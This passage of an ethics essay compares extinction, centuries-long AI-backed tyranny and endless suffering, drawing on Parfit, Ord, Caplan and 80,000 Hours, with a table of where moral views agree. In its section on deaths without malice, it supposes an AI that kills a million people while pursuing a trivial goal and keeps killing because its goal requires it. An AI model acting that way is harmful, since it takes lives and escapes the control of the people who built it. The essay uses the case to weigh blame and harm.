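AI could make the most difference to succession, because software doesn't grow old and its owners can copy it unchanged. A regime run securely by machines, as in the AI-enabled coups that Davidson and his colleagues fear, would also do without many of the officials who might lose faith in it. But a founder who relied on AI to preserve his regime would have to be sure that the AI would keep his aims for centuries, which would mean solving much the same problem that makes loss of control a danger.

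To last 1,000 years, a tyranny would have to be far more stable than any in the past. The Soviet system lasted 74 years after the 1917 revolution. If regimes like it had a one-in-74 chance of ending each year, only about one in 800,000 would last 1,000 years. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting that long, AI would have to reduce the regime's yearly risk of collapse to about a twentieth of that level.

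Caplan (Econlib, 2008) estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He called this a guess and said he had never lost a night's sleep over it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk of perpetual tyranny much lower, since most long-lasting regimes would end eventually. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, also rates a permanent, expanding AI-backed tyranny as low in plausibility, but moderate to high in severity, and says these ratings are based on intuition.

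A tyranny that eventually ends can still be classed with extinction as an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, uses that term for a regime that destroys almost all of humanity's chances of a good future. If those chances remain after the regime falls, he calls it a dark age.

### Suffering worse than extinction

Philosophers and strategists argued about a similar choice during the Cold War, under the slogan "better red than dead". McMahan (1986) thought the debate was greatly oversimplified, because no real policy offered a plain choice between Soviet rule and nuclear war. Most people under past tyrannies presumably preferred living to dying, which is some reason to think ordinary tyranny, even a very long one, is less bad than extinction.

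That reason fails if the victims' lives are so bad that they would have been better off never existing. Extinction would end suffering, while a future with much more misery than happiness would be worse than no future. 80,000 Hours says that a perpetual dystopia could be worse than extinction, and adds that simulated beings, if they could suffer, might be even easier for rulers to control. In one of Martin's scenarios, AI propaganda spreads an ideology that glorifies suffering and keeps it going indefinitely. Nobody has shown that this is likely, and even a cruel ruler would need some reason to maintain so much misery.

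Someone who thinks that people who are never born lose nothing can still accept this ranking, since the victims of such a regime would exist and suffer. That view makes endless misery look worse relative to extinction than Parfit's does, because it gives no weight to the happy lives that extinction would prevent.

### Deaths without malice

Suppose an AI killed a million people while pursuing some trivial goal, without wanting to hurt them. Each of them would lose the rest of their life, just as a murder victim does. Even the destruction of humanity, which Sidgwick considered a great crime, would be bad because of the happiness it prevented, in Parfit's account of the utilitarian view. That loss would be just as large if nobody had meant to cause it.

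Intention affects blame, but an AI's lack of malice would not excuse its makers if they had been reckless. In *The Further Future*, Parfit says that someone who leaves a man-trap on his land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later, although the child had not been born when he left it. Sharing the work among many companies would not remove the blame either. Parfit imagines torturers who each make an imperceptible difference to the pain of a thousand victims. Together they cause severe pain, and he thinks each of them acts very wrongly. A developer that knowingly adds slightly to a large shared risk is in a somewhat similar position.

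Some people may think that murder makes the outcome itself worse, as well as the killer more blameworthy. Even without counting future lives, each intended death would have to count for more than 30 accidental ones for the 262 million deaths in Rummel's highest total to outweigh the accidental killing of everyone alive. A smaller factor could still change closer comparisons, such as one between a genocide and an AI accident that killed twice as many people.

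Purpose also helps predict whether the harm will continue. A driver who hits someone by accident normally stops, but an AI whose goal required people's deaths would keep going, as a murderer might, whether or not it felt anything like hatred.

### Where the views agree

The table compares how bad the outcomes would be, setting blame aside. The middle column counts the good lives that extinction would prevent, and the last column counts only harm to people who exist at some time. Both columns add up harms to different people, which some contractualists refuse to do.

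| Comparison | If preventing good lives is a loss | If only people who exist can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Killing everyone alive, or the Second World War | Killing everyone is worse | Killing everyone is worse |
| Going from peace to 99% dead, or from 99% to 100% | The last 1% is worse, unless later risk is very high | The first 99% is worse |
| Everyone freely choosing to have no children, or the Second World War | Extinction is worse if the future would be good | The war is worse |
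| Killing everyone, or a very long tyranny with lives still worth living | Killing everyone is usually worse | Depends on how bad each year of oppression is |
| Killing everyone, or vast misery without end | Endless misery is worse | Endless misery is worse |

The disputed rows matter most when protecting against one danger increases another. Close surveillance of every laboratory and data centre might prevent an engineered pandemic or a rogue AI, but it would also give a future tyrant a powerful tool. In Econlib, Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government that turns totalitarian. Someone who thinks extinction would destroy trillions of good future lives has reason to accept a greater risk of tyranny to prevent it than someone who counts only the people alive at the time.
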